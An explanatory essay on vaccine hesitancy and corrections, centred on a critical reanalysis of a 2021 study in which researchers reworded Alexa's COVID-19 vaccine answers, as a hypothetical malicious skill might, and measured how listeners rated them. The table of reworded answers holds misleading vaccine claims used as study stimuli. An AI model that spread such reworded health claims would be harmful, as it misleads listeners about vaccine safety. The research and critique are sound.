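# Vaccine Beliefs, Voice Assistants and Belief Echoes: Why Corrections Often Fail

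## Vaccine beliefs, spoken answers and how change is measured

Vaccine hesitancy is reluctance or refusal to get vaccinated, or to have one's children vaccinated, when a vaccine is available. Health agencies, doctors and technology companies often respond by correcting false claims about vaccines, hoping to change people's minds. In 2021, researchers tested this approach in two fairly new settings, Amazon's voice assistant Alexa and the warning labels that Twitter (now X) put on posts about COVID-19 vaccines. How well such corrections work depends largely on what counts as a change of mind. A person may learn that a claim is false but still dislike the vaccine, or may have a favorable view of the vaccine but never get it.

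In the United States, 4.2% of kindergartners, or about 155,000 children, had an exemption from one or more vaccines in the 2025–26 school year, up from 3.6% the year before, according to CDC's *Vaccination Coverage and Exemptions among Kindergartners* (2024), which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention updated in August 2026. Coverage with the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella, fell to 92.4%. It was 95.2% in 2019–20, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *New CDC Data Shows Increase in Vaccine Exemptions and Less Vaccine Coverage* (2026), and the whole rise in exemptions since then is non-medical, meaning that parents gave religious or personal reasons. Measles spreads so easily that a community generally needs more than 95% coverage to protect its unvaccinated members, and all but 11 states are now below that level.

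But these are counts of paperwork, so they are only a rough guide to opinion. CDC also reports that about 280,000 kindergartners had no record of a completed MMR series. Even if every exempt child were among them, about 125,000 would have neither the record nor an exemption. Some of their parents may be hesitant, while others may have missed an appointment or lost a form.

In June, the US health policy research organisation KFF (2026) published a survey of 2,480 adults, in which 81% were very or somewhat confident that the MMR vaccine is safe for children. Among parents, 22% had at some point skipped or delayed a recommended childhood vaccine, excluding those for flu and COVID-19.

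### Belief, attitude and intention

For example, a mother whose one-year-old is due for the MMR vaccine might know that the 1990s study behind the autism scare was retracted, and accept that the vaccine does not cause autism. That is her belief, what she takes to be true of the vaccine. She might still feel uneasy about it, perhaps because it combines three vaccines in one injection, and this unfavourable feeling is her attitude. If she refuses when the clinic calls and plans to keep refusing, that plan is her intention. A doctor who asked only about autism would think she had been persuaded, while a school nurse who saw only the child's record might wrongly conclude that she believed the autism myth.

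Her worry about the combined injection is a realistic example. In October KFF (2026) reported that about half of parents wrongly believe that spacing vaccines out is healthier for children, even though confidence in many long-standing childhood vaccines is high among supporters of both parties. Not long before, an executive order from President Trump had called for splitting MMR into three vaccines given over several visits. Someone who declines MMR because they believe spacing vaccines out is healthier holds a different false belief from the one about autism, so a correction about autism would not change it.

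The June poll gives some idea of how often parents' vaccine beliefs and behaviour differ. KFF asked whether it was true that MMR vaccines "have been proven to cause autism in children". Of the parents who had skipped or delayed a vaccine, 57% said this was definitely or probably true, so roughly four in ten did not endorse it. This group is small, around 150 people, and the vaccine they skipped or delayed need not have been MMR. Among parents who had kept their children up to date, the figure was 30%. Because up-to-date parents are much more numerous, this works out to about two thirds of all the parents who lean towards the autism claim having kept their children's vaccines up to date.

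People can also say, within a single interview, that they believe a claim against a vaccine and that they trust the vaccine. In the same survey, 26% of adults called the autism claim definitely or probably true, and 81% were confident in MMR's safety. These figures total 107%, so at least about 7% of adults must have given both answers. They may think the risk is small, or they may not have thought about it much. Only 4% of adults said the claim was definitely true, and 33% said it was definitely false. Nearly all the rest chose "probably true" or "probably false". KFF calls these people the "malleable middle", but that name may be too hopeful, because some of them may be guessing about a question they have never considered rather than showing that they are open to evidence.

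Official definitions of hesitancy have changed to reflect such gaps. In 2014 a World Health Organization (WHO) advisory group defined hesitancy as delaying or refusing vaccines when vaccination services are available. Since 2022 the WHO has defined it as "a motivational state of being conflicted about, or opposed to, getting vaccinated". The Communication Initiative gives both definitions. *WHO Position Paper Addresses Behavioral and Social Drivers of Vaccine Uptake*, from Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, explains that the change was meant to separate intention from behaviour. A father who complains about a vaccine but takes his daughter for her injection on time may be hesitant under the newer definition, though not under the older one.

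WHO's *Understanding the behavioural and social drivers of vaccine uptake* (2022) places hesitancy under motivation, together with intention and willingness. It has separate categories for what people think and feel about vaccines and diseases, social influences such as a recommendation to vaccinate, and practical obstacles such as the cost of getting to a clinic. It criticizes many earlier surveys for seeking a single explanation of low uptake in people's thoughts and feelings. The same criticism applies to corrections, since even a convincing answer about autism can only address the part of low uptake that comes from beliefs about autism.

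### One answer, spoken aloud

A voice assistant is software that answers spoken questions aloud, on a phone or on a smart speaker, a standalone device with the assistant built in. It differs from a screen in ways that matter for persuasion. A parent who types a question about vaccines and autism into a search engine gets a page of links, can see who publishes each one, and can open several and return to any of them. On a social media feed, a claim about vaccines and autism appears with an account name and other users' replies and likes. A voice assistant gives one answer, often without naming a source. The parent doesn't see other people's reactions and can't reread the answer. She can ask again, and some speakers have screens, but usually she has only what she heard and her existing beliefs to go on.

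Prior opinion may therefore strongly influence how people judge a spoken answer. In *Hey Alexa, What do You Know About the COVID-19 Vaccine?* (2021), an experiment with reworded vaccine answers, participants judged Alexa's accuracy by how closely a response fitted their own beliefs. They might have judged a web page the same way. Some of what Alexa says comes from skills, which are third-party applications, rather than from Amazon. The same paper warns that a person with no experience as a developer can easily make a skill and share it through Amazon's store.

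AI chatbots such as ChatGPT fall between smart speakers and search pages. Like speakers, they tend to give one composed answer, but the user can reread it, ask for sources and argue back. The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026) quotes one explanation for their appeal, which is that people get "an executive summary" and no longer have to comb through ten, twenty or thirty links.

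*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% of US adults use chatbots for at least one health reason, based on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026. Speed was the most common reason, at 28% of all adults, while 18% ask about things they are uncomfortable discussing. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) gives a similar figure, 32% over the past year. Regular use is less common but growing. In KFF's polls, the share who consult AI about health at least weekly rose from 13% in June 2024 to 20% in May 2026.

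Less data is available on voice alone. Pew Research Center's *Roughly 1 in 3 U.S. adults have a smart speaker* (2026) covers ownership. EMARKETER's *Smart speakers’ next growth opportunity is health*, an article from a market research firm, cites a 2026 consumer survey in which 34% of smart speaker owners said they ask their devices health questions, up from 26% in 2024. Among users aged 65 and over, the share rose from 11% to 21%. Together, the two sources suggest that about one US adult in nine asks a smart speaker about health, though the surveys differ and the health questions include requests to find a doctor.

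Many older people are also wary of information from AI. The University of Michigan National Poll on Healthy Aging surveyed 2,883 adults aged 50 and over in February 2025. About half (51%) had used a voice assistant in the past year, and 14% had ever used AI, by speech or by typing, to get health information. Nearly half (46%) had little or no trust in AI-generated information, and 92% wanted to know whether information came from a person or from AI. According to the poll report, voice assistants still rarely provide this detail, unlike many search engines.

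Smart speakers have changed since the 2021 experiments. EMARKETER (2026) now counts devices that run Alexa+ or Google's Gemini, AI-based successors to the older assistants, as smart speakers. Findings about the Alexa of 2021 may not apply to these newer assistants.

### Three ways for a correction to fail

A correction is a message saying that a claim is false, with or without an explanation. Soft moderation means leaving disputed content up with a warning attached, as Twitter did with misleading posts about COVID-19 vaccines.

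Now suppose the mother initially believed that MMR causes autism, and the speaker in her kitchen told her it does not. She might not believe the answer. Her belief would then stay the same, and there would be no reason to expect her attitude or plans to change. She may be firmly convinced, but she may also distrust Amazon or have misheard.

She might instead believe the answer and feel no better about the vaccine. The political scientist Emily Thorson uses the term "belief echo" for an effect of misinformation on attitudes that remains after a person accepts the correction. Remaining unease can also have other causes. A mother who worries about three vaccines in one injection might feel just as uneasy if she had never heard anything about autism.

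At worst, she would come away more certain that MMR causes autism than she was before she asked. Researchers call this a backfire effect.

These responses to a correction call for different remedies. Someone who disbelieves it might accept it from a messenger they trust more, such as their own doctor. Someone who already accepts that MMR does not cause autism doesn't need more proof, but does need to talk about whatever else is bothering them. If corrections often backfired, there would be a case for saying nothing.

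### What it takes to show that a belief moved

It is hard to tell from a poll which of these has happened. KFF found that 35% of adults who consult AI about health at least weekly lean towards the autism claim, compared with 20% of those who never do. The gap remains after controlling for age, race and ethnicity, education and partisanship. Chatbots may mislead people, or people who already doubt their doctors may be quicker to consult a chatbot. A survey that questions each person only once can't establish whether the chatbot use or the doubt came first.

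Repeating the poll with different samples of people doesn't show how many individuals changed their minds. The share of adults who called the autism claim definitely or probably true was 24% in June 2023 and 26% in May 2026. Similar totals would appear if nobody had changed their mind or if equal numbers had changed in opposite directions.

To see whether an answer moved a belief, a researcher needs a comparison. One way is to ask the same people before and after they hear it. This is better than asking once, but people's answers drift for other reasons: they see the news, or guess what the researcher hopes to find, or just answer less carefully the second time. The stronger method is random assignment. The researcher decides by something like a coin toss who hears the correction and who hears something irrelevant, say a weather forecast, so that the two groups differ at the start only by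 chance. With both a before-and-after measure and a control group, the estimate is

effect = (after − before, for those who heard the correction) − (after − before, for those who did not).

Suppose 400 parents are randomly assigned to either a correction group or a control group. They rate the statement "MMR causes autism" from 1 (definitely false) to 4 (definitely true), and both groups start at an average of 2.8. The average falls to 2.5 among those who hear the correction and to 2.7 in the control group. The correction's effect is −0.2, not −0.3, because the control group's average fell by 0.1 without it. If the groups are large enough, researchers can skip the first measurement and compare 2.5 with 2.7 directly.

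To conclude that the correction failed, the researcher would need to find an effect close to zero in a study large enough to detect a worthwhile one. With twenty parents instead of four hundred, random variation could easily hide a true effect of −0.2. A backfire effect would be a positive number. Detecting a belief echo takes more work, because the researcher has to measure attitudes as well as beliefs and compare them with the attitudes of people who never heard the false claim.

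Many experiments on vaccine misinformation measure perceived accuracy instead. In *Two Truths and a Lie* (2021), Alexa read tweets about COVID-19 vaccines aloud, and participants rated each one on a four-point scale from "not at all accurate" to "very accurate". A separate question asked whether they would get a COVID-19 vaccine. The paper classes that question as a measure of attitudes, although it measures intention.

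An accuracy rating records how accurate a listener finds a statement at one moment. If the mother hears that MMR does not cause autism and rates this "not very accurate", her belief may not have changed, or she may have been certain of the opposite a minute earlier and be starting to doubt it. If she rates it "very accurate", she may have thought so for years. Random assignment can show that a warning lowers the rating of a tweet, but the rating still measures only how accurate she finds the tweet. The researcher has to ask her separately what she believed about the vaccine beforehand and whether she believes it any less now.

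## What listeners made of reworded vaccine answers from Alexa

Filipo Sharevski and three colleagues at DePaul University in Chicago asked listeners how accurate each of Alexa's vaccine answers was and what they believed about vaccines, but asked about beliefs only once, after people had heard the answers. They ran the experiment in January and February 2021, when the first doses were going to health workers and care-home residents, and reported it in a preprint, *Hey Alexa, What do You Know About the COVID-19 Vaccine?* The 210 participants were US adults who had owned or used an Alexa device and had seen at least one article or post about COVID-19 vaccines.

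In an earlier study, *Meet Malexa, Alexa's Malicious Twin*, Sharevski, Babin and colleagues (2020) played original or reworded headlines about workplace safety to 220 people in a Chicago lab. Listeners who heard phrases such as "a slap on the wrist" instead of "fines" thought the government's response was less adequate, and the difference was large (r = .512).

Vaccines were a harder subject for such a test, because by early 2021 most people had already heard a great deal about them.

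### What the two groups heard

The researchers could not bring people into a lab, so they recorded a user asking Alexa six questions and played participants the recordings. One group heard answers compiled from the CDC's and vaccine manufacturers' websites. The other heard the same answers with some wording changed. The researchers told everyone that they were testing how useful Alexa was for vaccine awareness, and explained the real purpose afterwards. They asked participants to rate each answer "to the best of your knowledge" on the four-point scale of perceived accuracy.

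| Question to Alexa | Original answer | Reworded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the vaccine safe? | Trials showed two vaccines to be "safe and effective" | Trials showed them "not to have serious adverse effects" |
| Who would get it first? | CDC recommends health workers and care-home residents | CDC recommends the same people, "by state-determined lottery" |
| Does it have side effects? | Fever and headaches are common; hives and wheezing are less common | Hives and wheezing are common; high fever and "debilitating headaches" are less common |
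| Any long-term side effects? | Too early to know; the makers have immunity from liability for unforeseen problems | Too early to know; "there is no one to blame in a U.S. court of law" |
| Has it been tested? | Pfizer's vaccine is 95% effective and Moderna's 94.5% | Pfizer's is 5% ineffective and Moderna's 5.5% |
| Can I still get COVID-19 afterwards? | The vaccine should give immunity for at least a year | People can catch the virus within a year of vaccination |

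The researchers meant to keep the facts and change only how they sounded. The testing answer comes closest to doing so. In Pfizer's trial, 170 people caught COVID-19, of whom 162 had received the placebo and 8 the vaccine. If the two arms of the trial were the same size, the vaccine's effectiveness was

1 − 8/162 = 0.951, or about 95%.

The remaining 5% is the ratio of the 8 cases among vaccinated people to the 162 in the placebo group, so "5 percent ineffective" describes the same result as "95 percent effective". But the reworded answer seems to leave out the placebo cases and draw attention to the eight vaccinated people who caught the virus. A listener could easily misread the figure as meaning that one vaccinated person in twenty will fall ill.

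Other rewordings changed the facts. One referred to a lottery that CDC had not recommended, although Minnesota and Pennsylvania were already using one for some high-risk groups. The side-effects answer swapped common reactions with less common ones, so a listener would expect hives and wheezing, which can be signs of an allergic reaction, more often than a high fever. The liability answer changed a protection for manufacturers into a claim that nobody could be held accountable.

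The last answer replaced one claim with another, but both could be true, since a vaccine can protect most people for a year while some vaccinated people still catch the virus. In the safety answer, "not to have serious adverse effects" is close to "safe" but leaves out whether the vaccine works. The researchers describe this change inconsistently, in one place as stressing adverse effects over safety and in another as a more explicit assurance that the vaccines are safe.

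### Three differences out of six

Listeners rated the reworded answers as less accurate than the originals on who would be vaccinated first, liability and testing, typically calling them "not very accurate". They rated the original answer on who would go first "very accurate". The researchers found no significant difference on safety, side effects or whether people could still catch COVID-19 (which they call efficacy).

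They compared the groups with the Mann–Whitney U test, which suits ratings because it uses only their order and does not assume that the points on the scale are evenly spaced. The test pairs every listener in one group with every listener in the other. The listener with the higher rating wins the pair, and a tie counts as half a win for each side. U is one group's total wins.

The researchers report neither the size of each group nor how they assigned people to one or the other. Assuming an equal split, there were 105 people in each group, which makes 105 × 105 = 11,025 pairs. If the wording made no difference, each side would win about half of them, or 5,512.5. For the question of who goes first, U was 3867. Since the original answer scored higher, this must be the number of wins for the reworded one:

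3867 / 11,025 = 0.35

So the person who heard the original gave the higher rating in about 65% of pairs, with ties counted as half. A somewhat uneven split, such as 95 and 115, would give almost the same result. The last column shows the shares for all six questions, calculated the same way and assuming that U always counts the reworded group's wins.

| Question | U | p | Pairs won by the original answer |
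|---|---|---|---|
| Who goes first | 3867 | below .001 | 65% |
| Testing | 3880 | below .001 | 65% |
| Liability | 4357 | .009 | 60% |
| Safety | 4968.5 | .207 | 55% |
| Side effects | 5557.5 | .808 | 50% |
| Efficacy | 5626 | .591 | 49% |

A share of 65% indicates a clear but moderate difference. The difference sounds larger when one group's verdict is described as "very accurate" and the other's as "not very accurate", which are two steps apart on a four-step scale. Many people who heard about the lottery must have rated that answer at least as highly as many who heard the original rated theirs.

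The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the wording had no effect. The researchers called a result significant if p was below .05. With six independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm at that level is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. A common precaution, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives .05 / 6 = .0083. The results for who goes first and for testing are well below this threshold, while the liability result, at .009, is just above it. The correction is strict, and the liability wording may still have had an effect, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the other two.

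The safety result is also inconclusive. With groups of this size, the uncertainty around its 55% runs from roughly 47% to 63%, which includes both no effect and an effect as large as the one for liability. The estimates for side effects and efficacy are much closer to an even split.

### When a low rating is good judgment

The researchers call the three lower ratings misperceptions and conclude that a malicious skill could mislead people about these topics. A low accuracy rating is a misperception only if the answer was true, because a listener who gives a false answer a low rating is correct.

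In its answer about vaccine lotteries, Alexa attributed to CDC a recommendation that CDC had not made. Listeners tended to rate the answer "not very accurate", and they were right. If someone had built the skill to spread a rumour about the lotteries, this result would count as a failure, since many people did not believe it.

The researchers' claim can be read more favourably. The reworded answer still contained a true statement, that health workers and care-home residents should come first, and a skill that attached a false detail to it might lead people to reject the true part too. That would be a real harm, and it seems to be what the researchers mean by users ignoring "otherwise valid information". But each participant gave one rating for the whole answer, so someone who knew who was first in line and objected only to the lottery would give the same low rating as someone who now doubted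 the entire recommendation. Asking participants afterwards who was due to be vaccinated first would have separated the two.

The testing answer is better evidence of misperception. "95 percent effective" and "5 percent ineffective" describe the same result, but listeners rated the second version as less accurate. Each person heard only one version, so the inconsistency is between groups, not within any individual. Perhaps the negative wording made the vaccine sound worse than listeners knew it to be. "Ineffective" is also an odd word to hear with such a small number, and people who remembered "95 percent" from the news may have thought Alexa had got it wrong. The researchers did not ask how well participants thought the vaccine worked after hearing the answer, so the lower rating applies only to Alexa's sentence. The workplace-safety experiment avoided this problem by asking people what they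 thought of the government's response itself, not how accurate the headlines were.

The liability answer falls between these cases. It overstated a real legal protection, so some loss of perceived accuracy was deserved.

Side effects may be the most worrying of the six topics, even though the researchers count it among those on which Alexa could not induce misperceptions. The reworded answer was wrong about which reactions were common, yet listeners as a group rated it about as accurate as the correct one. The researchers suggest that the long list overwhelmed people, who then judged the answer by a few familiar items such as "flu-like symptoms". This is plausible because listeners can't look back over a spoken list. If so, they missed the error. A parent who thinks wheezing is an ordinary reaction might be slower to call a doctor, though the study doesn't show that anyone came to believe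 this from Alexa.

If the standard is whether the answers were true, listeners may have misperceived the answers about testing, where they marked down a correct figure, and side effects, where they did not mark down an error. The researchers' own list includes only one of these topics.

### Ratings, beliefs and plans

After hearing the recordings, participants said how much they agreed with two statements. The first was that they did not favor COVID-19 vaccines because they believed the vaccines were unsafe. The second was that vaccination was unnecessary because natural herd immunity exists, meaning that enough people are already immune to stop the virus from spreading.

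Among those who heard the reworded answers, agreement with the safety statement correlated with the rating of the safety answer at r = .382. Agreement with the immunity statement correlated with the rating of the answer about catching COVID-19 after vaccination at r = .352. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in ratings that goes along with each belief, about 15% and 12%. The researchers interpret these results to mean that people who thought the vaccines unsafe found it less accurate that trials had shown no serious adverse effects, and that people who believed in herd immunity found it more accurate that vaccinated people could still catch the virus.

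The questions made some link of this kind almost inevitable. Participants rated accuracy to the best of their knowledge, and someone who thought a vaccine was dangerous could hardly rate a claim that it had no serious adverse effects as accurate. The safety statement also combined an unfavorable attitude toward the vaccines with the belief that they are unsafe. A person who disliked them for another reason, such as distrust of the government, would have had no good way to answer it.

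The researchers report these correlations only for the reworded answers. They set out to test whether beliefs mattered differently for the two versions, but judging that also requires the correlations for people who heard the original answers. If beliefs predicted those people's ratings just as strongly, the rewording would not explain the link between beliefs and ratings.

Ratings followed a similar pattern when the researchers compared listeners by their vaccination plans. They classed 49 of the 210 participants as hesitant about getting vaccinated themselves. Hesitant listeners typically rated the reworded safety answer "not very accurate", while those who planned to be vaccinated rated it "somewhat accurate". The hesitant group typically rated the answer that people can catch the virus within a year of vaccination "somewhat accurate", and the willing group rated it "not very accurate".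 When the researchers asked instead whether children should be vaccinated, they found the same split on safety but no significant difference on efficacy.

This reversal is the most interesting result in the study. If hesitant people had simply distrusted Alexa, they should have marked down both answers. They seem to have judged by what the answer implied about the vaccine, accepting the unfavorable one and doubting the favorable one. (The researchers blur this in their discussion, where they write that hesitant people tended to find the content inaccurate, without mentioning that on efficacy the opposite happened.)

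They also treat the pattern as a bias of hesitant people, but on efficacy the hesitant group was closer to the truth. Eight vaccinated people in Pfizer's trial had already caught COVID-19, and these same listeners heard about those cases in the reworded answer on testing. Even so, people who wanted the vaccine tended to rate as inaccurate the statement that a vaccinated person could be infected within a year. Their existing views may have biased their ratings too, in the vaccine's favor.

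Political leaning made no significant difference to how accurate people found either version. The researchers find this reassuring, and suggest that people argue about vaccines with opponents on Twitter but see little point in arguing with Alexa. A simpler possibility is that the study missed a real political difference in ratings, which could easily happen with so few conservatives. The sample had 125 liberals, 59 moderates and only 26 conservatives, or about 13 conservatives per group if they were evenly split. Even a simple percentage based on 13 people can have a margin of error of 27 points either way.

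Conservatives were more often hesitant about vaccination (14 of 26, or 54%) than moderates (17 of 59, or 29%) or liberals (18 of 125, or 14%). For vaccinating children, the shares were 62%, 27% and 22%. If hesitant people rated some answers differently, conservatives' ratings of those answers should have differed at least slightly from liberals'. The null result for politics is therefore more likely to reflect the small number of conservatives than any special quality of a voice assistant.

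### Figures that do not fit together

A more basic problem with the evidence linking beliefs to ratings is that the preprint's figures are inconsistent with its text. The printed questionnaire scores agreement with each belief statement from 1 ("Totally") to 4 ("Not at All"), so a high score means the person rejects the statement. Accuracy ratings run from 1 ("not at all accurate") to 4 ("very accurate"). A positive correlation therefore means that people who reject the statement tend to rate the answer as more accurate.

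A positive correlation fits what the researchers write about safety, since people who reject the idea that the vaccines are unsafe should find the statement that the vaccines have no serious adverse effects more accurate. But it contradicts what they write about immunity. It would mean that people who reject natural herd immunity found the reworded answer more accurate, while the researchers write that people who believe in it did.

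The researchers may have reversed the scores before analysing them, so that a high number meant agreement. In that case, their description of the immunity result would be correct, but their description of the safety result would be wrong. Both descriptions can be correct only if they scored the two statements in opposite directions, and nothing in the preprint indicates that they did.

Correa-Rodríguez, Rueda-Medina and colleagues (2022) also used the printed direction in *COVID-19 vaccine literacy in patients with systemic autoimmune diseases*. They put almost identical statements to patients, most of them in Spain, and scored answers from 1 (total agreement) to 4 (total disagreement). Their middle options were "partially agree" and "partially disagree", whereas those in the Alexa questionnaire are "A Little" (2) and "Partially" (3). This order places someone who agrees a little nearer to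 total agreement than someone who agrees partially. If participants saw the options in that form, some may have been unsure which to pick.

The workplace-safety study has a similar mismatch. Sharevski and colleagues print a scale from 1 ("extremely adequate") to 7 ("extremely inadequate"), but the group they describe as finding the government's response inadequate averaged 2.5, and the group they describe as finding it adequate averaged 4.76. The printed labels appear to be reversed. A similar error could explain one of the vaccine correlations, but not both.

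The wording of the belief statements is also uncertain. The results refer to COVID-19 vaccines and natural herd immunity, but the questionnaire refers to vaccines in general and natural immunity. This matters because someone might well accept childhood vaccines and still think COVID-19 vaccines are unsafe.

The hesitancy results rest on chi-square tests with impossible values. A chi-square test compares the counts in a table with the counts to be expected if the two answers had nothing to do with each other. It has a maximum:

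χ² ≤ N × (k − 1)

where N is the number of people and k is the number of rows or columns in the table, whichever is smaller. Participants could answer yes, no or "I don't know" about getting vaccinated, so with 210 people the maximum is 210 × 2 = 420. The preprint gives 5112 for the safety answer and 13004 for efficacy. For the question about children, which allowed only yes or no, the maximum is 210 and the preprint gives 886.

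The p-values don't match these numbers either. The one printed beside 5112 is .009, which corresponds to a chi-square of about 6.8. A missing decimal point wouldn't explain the mismatch, since 5.112 would give a p-value of .024. The figures may be another statistic, mislabelled, such as a sum of ranks, which can run into the thousands. The researchers describe in words a reversal between safety and efficacy among hesitant listeners, but readers can't check it until someone reanalyses the data.

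Some results in the preprint do not have this problem. The counts of hesitant people by political leaning give a chi-square of about 20.1, close to the printed 19.898. The text gives 6.7% as the share of liberals who were hesitant, but that figure is the 14 hesitant conservatives as a share of the whole sample. The six U tests are also at least possible. If the groups were equal in size and ties are ignored, the U values imply p-values of about .009 for liability and .22 for safety, close to those printed. For side effects and efficacy they imply .92 and .80, which are higher than the printed values but lead to the same conclusion.

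### From a correlation to a belief that would not move

The researchers conclude that on safety, side effects and efficacy, Alexa "wasn't able to dispel any biases that were rooted in personal beliefs".

1. On these three topics, changing the wording made no significant difference to perceived accuracy.
2. On safety and efficacy, ratings went along with what listeners believed and whether they planned to be vaccinated.
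3. People judge these topics from personal conviction, whereas the order of vaccination, liability and testing involve an outside body such as the government or a manufacturer.
4. So listeners' convictions decided their ratings, and Alexa failed to overcome those convictions.

The lack of a significant difference is fair evidence that the wording had little effect on ratings of side effects and efficacy, but weaker evidence for safety. We can infer little from it about conviction. The reworded safety answer kept most of the original meaning, so very different ratings would have been surprising. The researchers acknowledge that other rewordings could have produced different results.

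The link between beliefs and ratings is plausible, but problems with the scale and the chi-square values leave its details in doubt. For side effects, the preprint reports no such link, so nothing supports the claim that beliefs determined those ratings.

The researchers' division of the topics into personal and external ones looks like an explanation made up after seeing the results, and the testing answer doesn't fit it. That answer names the manufacturers but otherwise consists almost entirely of figures on how well the vaccines work. Yet the researchers class testing as external, where rewording mattered, and efficacy as personal, where it did not. How the answers were reworded would explain the results at least as well. One of the changes that lowered ratings introduced a lottery that the CDC had never recommended, and another turned a familiar 95% into an unfamiliar 5%.

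The last step, concluding that Alexa failed to dispel beliefs, needs evidence the study didn't collect, because the researchers did not ask what participants believed beforehand. Suppose a man starts the survey convinced that COVID-19 vaccines are unsafe. He hears that large trials found no serious adverse effects, is persuaded, and rates the answer "very accurate". A few minutes later he rejects the statement that the vaccines are unsafe. His responses would look exactly like those of a man who never doubted the vaccines. If Alexa's answers had persuaded dozens of people in this way, beliefs and ratings would still be correlated, and the correlation might even be stronger.

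A third factor, such as trust in health authorities, could also explain the correlation, even if neither the belief nor the rating influenced the other. People who trust health authorities are likely to believe that vaccines are safe and also to accept a statement that cites the US drug regulator, as the safety answer did.

The researchers also suggest that spoken warnings "may help break the confirmation bias feedback loop" in listeners, and repeat the suggestion in *Two Truths and a Lie*, their study of such warnings. In a feedback loop, people's beliefs would shape how they judge an answer, and that judgment would strengthen their beliefs. A single session with one measurement of belief can't show whether the beliefs grew stronger.

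Most of the limitations the researchers list concern how far the findings apply elsewhere. They studied six topics at one stage of the pandemic, with one assistant, in one country. They recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, and would have liked a larger sample with a better balance of gender and politics. Men made up 64% of participants, and 199 of the 210 were under 45. The researchers also note that frequent users of voice assistants may have become desensitized to what they hear from them. People who intend to be vaccinated may not plan to do it soon, and those who say no may not be refusing permanently, but the study did not ask either group for reasons. The timing of the belief questions matters most for the researchers' conclusion, but they do not list it as a limitation.

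Even so, the data would allow a partial test. If participants were randomly assigned to the two versions, any difference beyond chance between the groups' answers to the belief statements would be an effect of the wording. The preprint does not report this comparison, which would show only whether one version changed beliefs more than the other, because everyone in the study heard Alexa talk about vaccines. Testing whether hearing Alexa changed anyone's mind at all would have required a third group that listened to something else.

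## Personal conviction and how it shapes judgments of accuracy

The Alexa researchers attributed several of their results to personal conviction, but their two belief questions could not measure it. A personal conviction is an attitude that someone holds with certainty and sees as part of their identity or morals. Agreeing that COVID-19 vaccines are unsafe doesn't alone meet that definition, because one person might agree after reading an alarming headline that morning, and another because avoiding vaccines is central to how they raise their children.

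### What makes an attitude a conviction

A father may think flu vaccines aren't worth a trip to the clinic without having given them much thought. That is an opinion, and a free session at his daughter's school might be enough to get her vaccinated. A mother who turns down MMR because she thinks it contains aluminium is mistaken about a fact. MMR contains none, and the ingredient list could settle the matter.

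A man who wanted to put off a COVID-19 vaccine in January 2021 because its long-term effects were unknown had a reasonable doubt. Even according to the official answer in the Alexa experiment, it was too early to know them. Someone else might weigh the same uncertainty against the danger of the virus and get vaccinated, but his reason was true, and a year of safety data could have resolved his doubt.

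A mother with a conviction might believe that good parents keep artificial substances out of their children's bodies. She is sure she is right, and vaccinating her son would feel like betraying her principles and the friends who share them. The ingredients list that reassured the other mother would not address her main objection, which was never about aluminium.

A conviction requires more than certainty. Most people are certain of their blood group, but would accept a laboratory report that contradicted them. A nurse who sees vaccination as a duty to her patients also has a conviction, so convictions need not be false.

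Researchers can ask people directly about moral conviction, certainty and identity. The psychologist Linda Skitka, for example, asks people how far their position on an issue reflects their core moral beliefs. A 2023 replication of an earlier vaccine-correction experiment included a measure of identity, but the Alexa questionnaire didn't ask about any of the three.

Moral conviction may change which arguments people consider relevant. Rossen, Hurlstone and Lawrence (2016), in *Going with the Grain of Cognition*, argue that people who refuse vaccines because of deeply held beliefs tend to treat refusal as a moral rule rather than a preference to weigh against costs and benefits. If a parent holds such a rule, offering money or threatening to withhold welfare payments may cause outrage. Most of the evidence for this comes from subjects other than vaccines. The closest vaccine study they describe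 was a simulation in which compulsory vaccination increased anger among opponents and made hesitant participants less likely to vaccinate voluntarily in later rounds.

*Psychological mechanisms and interventions directed at vaccination attitudes*, a review of 39 studies, lists morals among the sources of anti-vaccination attitudes, along with beliefs and individual characteristics. Only six of those studies tested ways to change people's minds.

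Few of the adults KFF surveyed called the claim linking vaccines to autism definitely true, so certainty about it seems uncommon. But this finding doesn't show how many people have a conviction against vaccines, because someone might reject the autism claim and still feel certain that no government should tell parents what to inject.

### The motives behind vaccine rejection

In *The Psychological Roots of Anti-Vaccination Attitudes*, Hornsey, Harris and Fielding (2018) found almost no relationship between education and attitudes to vaccination (r = −.009). They surveyed 5,323 people online in 24 countries in spring 2016, with a little over 200 in each sample and a separate sample for Hong Kong. If hesitant people simply lacked information, those with more education should have had more favourable attitudes.

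They looked instead for what might make a person want to reject the evidence. To measure conspiracy belief, they asked about the assassination of John F. Kennedy, the death of Princess Diana, the 9/11 attacks and a supposed New World Order. They also measured disgust at blood and needles, reactance (a dislike of being told what to do) and a worldview that favours individual freedom and social hierarchy. The third column below is the squared correlation.

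| Characteristic | Correlation with anti-vaccination attitudes | Share of variation | Samples with a significant link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy belief | .334 | 11% | 25 of 25 |
| Reactance | .235 | 6% | 22 of 25 |
| Disgust at blood and needles | .201 | 4% | 17 of 25 |
| Individualistic, hierarchical worldview | .186 | 3% | 20 of 25 |

The result for conspiracy belief is the most impressive, partly because none of the four conspiracy theories mentions vaccines or health. In Australia, Canada, Germany, New Zealand, the UK and the US, conspiracy belief accounted for 17% to 27% of the variation in anti-vaccination attitudes. It remained the strongest predictor when the researchers included all four characteristics in one model with age, gender, education and politics. People one standard deviation higher in conspiracy belief scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on anti-vaccination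 attitudes, twice the figure for reactance.

Still, these are correlations from a single survey. Hornsey and colleagues point out that the influence could run the other way, because a parent who becomes worried about vaccines may look for information and come across conspiracy theories. They also measured attitudes, not whether anyone had been vaccinated.

Another problem is that their scale also picks up a good deal of ordinary unease. One item is about whether children should get fewer vaccines at one time, and roughly half of American parents hold a similar view about spacing. By the researchers' cut-offs, 54% of participants had moderately strong or strong anti-vaccination attitudes, but only 14.8% had strong ones. Few of the other 39% can have had a firm conviction against vaccines. The study is therefore better evidence about what accompanies concern than about what makes someone firmly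 refuse vaccines.

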